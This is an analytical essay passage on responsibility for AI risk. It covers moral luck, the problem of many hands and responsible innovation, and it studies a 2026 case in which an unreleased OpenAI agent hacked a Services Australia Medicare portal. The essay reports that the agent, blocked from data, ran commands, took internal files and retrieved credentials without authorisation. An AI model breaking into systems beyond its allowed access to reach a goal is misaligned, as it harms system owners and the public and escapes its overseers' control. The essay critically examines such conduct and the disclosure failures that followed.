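A company's denial is also more informative if the company has looked for problems. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that it had found no breaches of Australian government websites by its own models. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it had first reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that had reviewed none could truthfully have said the same, but its statement would have been very weak evidence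 that no breaches had occurred.

### Whether results should matter

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams gave the problem of moral luck its modern form in papers published in 1976. Nagel considered a truck driver who neglects his brakes. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, we blame him far more than an equally careless driver who never has to stop for a child. Yet the drivers differ only in something neither controlled, and most of us also believe people deserve blame only for what they control.

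Suppose a regulator has good evidence that a training run has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. She halts it for two months, and the danger turns out not to exist. A developer with the same evidence about another run goes ahead and produces a valuable medicine. Given what each of them knew, she may well have acted correctly and he took a terrible risk with other people's lives, even though the results make her decision look like a waste of two months and his look bold.

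Officials have reason to expect to be judged by results. David Sencer, who directed the US Centers for Disease Control, lost his job after the swine flu programme of 1976. A regulator who acts whenever the chance of danger is 10 percent will raise a false alarm about nine times in ten. If each false alarm ends a career, the next regulator will wait instead of acting.

Williams was less willing to set results aside. He imagined the painter Gauguin abandoning his family for a life of art, which Gauguin could justify to himself only if he became a great painter. A developer might likewise say that the medicine justified the gamble. But Williams allowed that even a successful Gauguin might be unable to justify himself to the family he had left, and the public is in the family's position.

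He also described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of a driver who felt only what a bystander feels and had no wish to make amends. A regulator whose false alarm ruined a small company could be in the lorry driver's position. She may owe the owners an explanation, and the government may owe them compensation, even though she decided well.

Results do provide some evidence about how risky a decision was. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the developer's gamble carried a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance of disaster. After a success, the probability that it was the more dangerous gamble falls to

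(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.41.

A single success has lowered the estimate only from 50 to 41 percent. Ten successes would bring it down to about 3 percent, but only if the risk stayed the same each time, and each new AI system is more capable than the last. If nobody would survive the disaster, judging by results fails altogether, because people could only ever observe the gambles that succeeded. It would be fairer to judge the regulator and the developer on records made before the outcome was known, including the evidence they had, the probabilities they assigned and who disagreed.

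### Many hands, and the claim that someone else would build it

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People often hold the person at the top responsible, but that person may have known nothing. They also often hold the whole group responsible, which usually means that no individual is held to account. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether she had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

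Many people shape an AI training run. One engineer configures the network, another writes the tasks, a manager sets the deadline and an executive decides how much to spend on monitoring. The system may then do something that none of them chose. People can still answer for their decisions to run it, give it access to the internet and choose what barriers to put around it. It may be that nobody can fairly answer for the particular act, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), because nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does.

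Developers also have the excuse that if they stopped, someone else would build the same thing. Thompson discussed an official's version of this excuse and did not accept that it removes responsibility. In 1973, Williams had described a sympathetic case in which George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. It is easy to see why George might accept, and a careful AI company could reason the same way about a careless rival.

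The claim that a rival would build the system anyway only partly excuses a company. If the company is six months ahead, stopping would delay the system by six months, so it remains responsible for the loss of that time. A rival's carelessness also doesn't justify the company's own. When five companies all make the claim, each may be right about what would happen if it alone stopped, but they could stop together. Each therefore has a duty to look for an agreement, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support such an effort. A company that lobbied against any such agreement would be helping to keep its rivals building, which is the situation it uses as its excuse.

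### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten tried to turn forward-looking responsibility into a working method in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). Their framework has four parts. Anticipation means asking early what a technology might do. Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and interests. Inclusion means involving the public and other outsiders before the important choices are made. Responsiveness means being able to change course based on what the other three reveal.

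They tried it on a British project to study ways of cooling the climate by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Its engineers wanted to test a balloon and hose one kilometre up, spraying only water. The test was nearly harmless, but it might lead to a riskier technology. The project's public funder had an independent panel review the plan. The panel wanted more work on public views and on how people might eventually use the technology, so the funder postponed the test. The researchers cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent application.

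The funder could insist on a delay because it controlled the money, and no competitor was about to launch a balloon first. Leading AI companies have private money and several competitors. In *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation* (2015), Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens argued that companies in general compete partly by knowing things that others don't, so they cannot be expected to share their plans as openly as the framework requires. A company that listened to the public and slowed down could lose its customers.

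The framework describes well what a conscientious developer would do, but it gives developers little reason to do it when that would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A law that applied the same duties to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies it could be enforced against.

### The Medicare portal

One case in 2026 raised most of these problems together. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, told Services Australia in September and admitted in October that it had handled the matter badly.

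IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The company had asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it gained access to the system behind the public pages of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, took internal files and wrote files of its own. Nobody had authorised this, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

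OpenAI could have foreseen that some agent would try to get around an obstacle, even if it could not have predicted that a question about skin medicines would end this way. It had been treating one of its models as highly capable of hacking since February, and it was running an experimental model on the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products. It owed it to website owners to have some way of noticing such attempts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff. It also now gives models in these research environments stored copies of web pages instead of live access. Neither fact proves that the tools were ready in June, though storing copies of web pages was already an established technique. Running the model without adequate monitoring is the equivalent of the unread journal in Smith's account.

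Services Australia had a duty to secure its portal. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Weak security doesn't excuse the breach, but the agency could have known about the weakness before OpenAI's model found it.

By late July, both OpenAI and Australian officials knew more. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. After that, officials could have asked OpenAI whether its agents had entered any Australian systems. They would probably have waited weeks for an answer, because OpenAI was only starting to review its earlier tests. OpenAI met its responsibility at that point by starting the review.

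OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so the company could no longer say it didn't know. It told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it was validating and investigating the facts. A few days of checking would have been reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes people's time. But Services Australia could not close the hole until it knew about it, and in the meantime anyone else might have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later claimed that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, 29 days was far longer than an attacker would have needed after finding the flaw.

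The extra weeks did not make the warning accurate either. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the aggregator HeadTopics, adds that Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally told. Either Altman knew about the breach and didn't mention it at the meeting, or his staff had gone about three weeks without telling him that their model had broken into a government system.

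OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and explained that an OpenAI model had found and used it. OpenAI should have called somebody senior and said plainly that there had been a break-in. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, a public page for reporting weaknesses in the agency's systems, directs people who want to report a cyber-attack to the Signals Directorate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. This illustrates the problem of many hands, since each person may have passed the matter to a colleague who seemed a sensible choice while nobody took it to a minister.

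The government was responsible for some of the delay from 10 September. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and found the email after almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an iTnews article, reports an audit which found that the agency had told the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches 50 or more days after learning of them. OpenAI's delay was shorter, at 29 days. The agency's record doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it suggests that a new deadline should bind government agencies as well as companies.

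OpenAI published its first six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* notes that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them, and that OpenAI uses a slower process for cases that affect other organisations. Some secrecy is sensible while a victim repairs its systems. The public learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

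By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI owed a full account and a serious search for other cases. Kwon conceded that the response was not good enough and that it is better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking for old breaches and eventually reporting one that it might have hidden. By the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that its review was going back to November 2025. Kwon said that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The faster warning suggests that the August delay had more to do with the company's procedures than with any technical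 obstacle.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. This is weaker than the requirement described in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, that AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue. Another is to explore a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Burke's reason was that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

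Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. It largely avoids Rosen's problem, because a court can examine what precautions the company took without finding an individual who knew. Heavy penalties could lead companies to keep quiet about problems or avoid looking for them, so the review also suggests protecting those who report incidents and near misses promptly.

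OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for this breach, which Albanese described as minor in terms of privacy. It was minor partly by luck, because the portal happened to hold aggregate statistics and because the agent had tried and failed, earlier in the same search, to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency. Judging the conduct only by its outcome would let OpenAI benefit from the other agency's better security.

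### Who may decide for everyone

Australians had no vote on whether OpenAI should run that model on the live internet. At present, a company that wants to develop more powerful AI can usually decide for itself, while a government needs a law to stop it. Free countries treat most activities this way, for good reason. This approach is harder to defend when the activity exposes the whole world to a risk, because the company is then also deciding for everyone else.

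There is a statistical problem with letting each company choose. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If each company can release a system on its own, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Giving each of five governments a veto creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic one could block a harmless system. If three of the five had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of wrongly releasing the dangerous system would fall below 1 percent. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because companies read the same research and feel the same commercial pressure, which makes their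 errors correlated.

Even a better procedure has to include the right people, and one democratic principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That conclusion is less strange for transformative AI than for most decisions, but nobody can organise such a vote, and future generations could not take part. The American government has the most legal power over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Americans elect it. Australia can punish a company that does business there but would need cooperation to inspect a training run in the United States.

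Jonas was pessimistic about elections and thought that a well-intentioned, well-informed autocracy might find it easier than a democracy to demand sacrifices for the future. He was probably right that voters dislike sacrifice, but citizens could not vote out an autocrat who misjudged AI, and advanced AI might make him impossible to remove by any other means.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane offer a more workable standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An international body can have a right to rule without a world election if democratic states continue to consent to it and if it avoids serious injustices, does better than the available alternatives, follows its own rules, and gives outsiders the information they need to challenge it. An agency that verified limits on AI training might meet these conditions. It would also need China's cooperation, which a standard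 built on the consent of democracies does not address. And governments would have to create it before a sudden transition began.

Until such a body exists, the harder a decision is for others to reverse, the more authority it should require. An elected government has enough authority to order a short pause with court review. A permanent worldwide ban would need something much closer to general consent, as would handing AI research over to systems that people could not later stop. No company has that consent, even if its judgement about the risk turns out to be correct.
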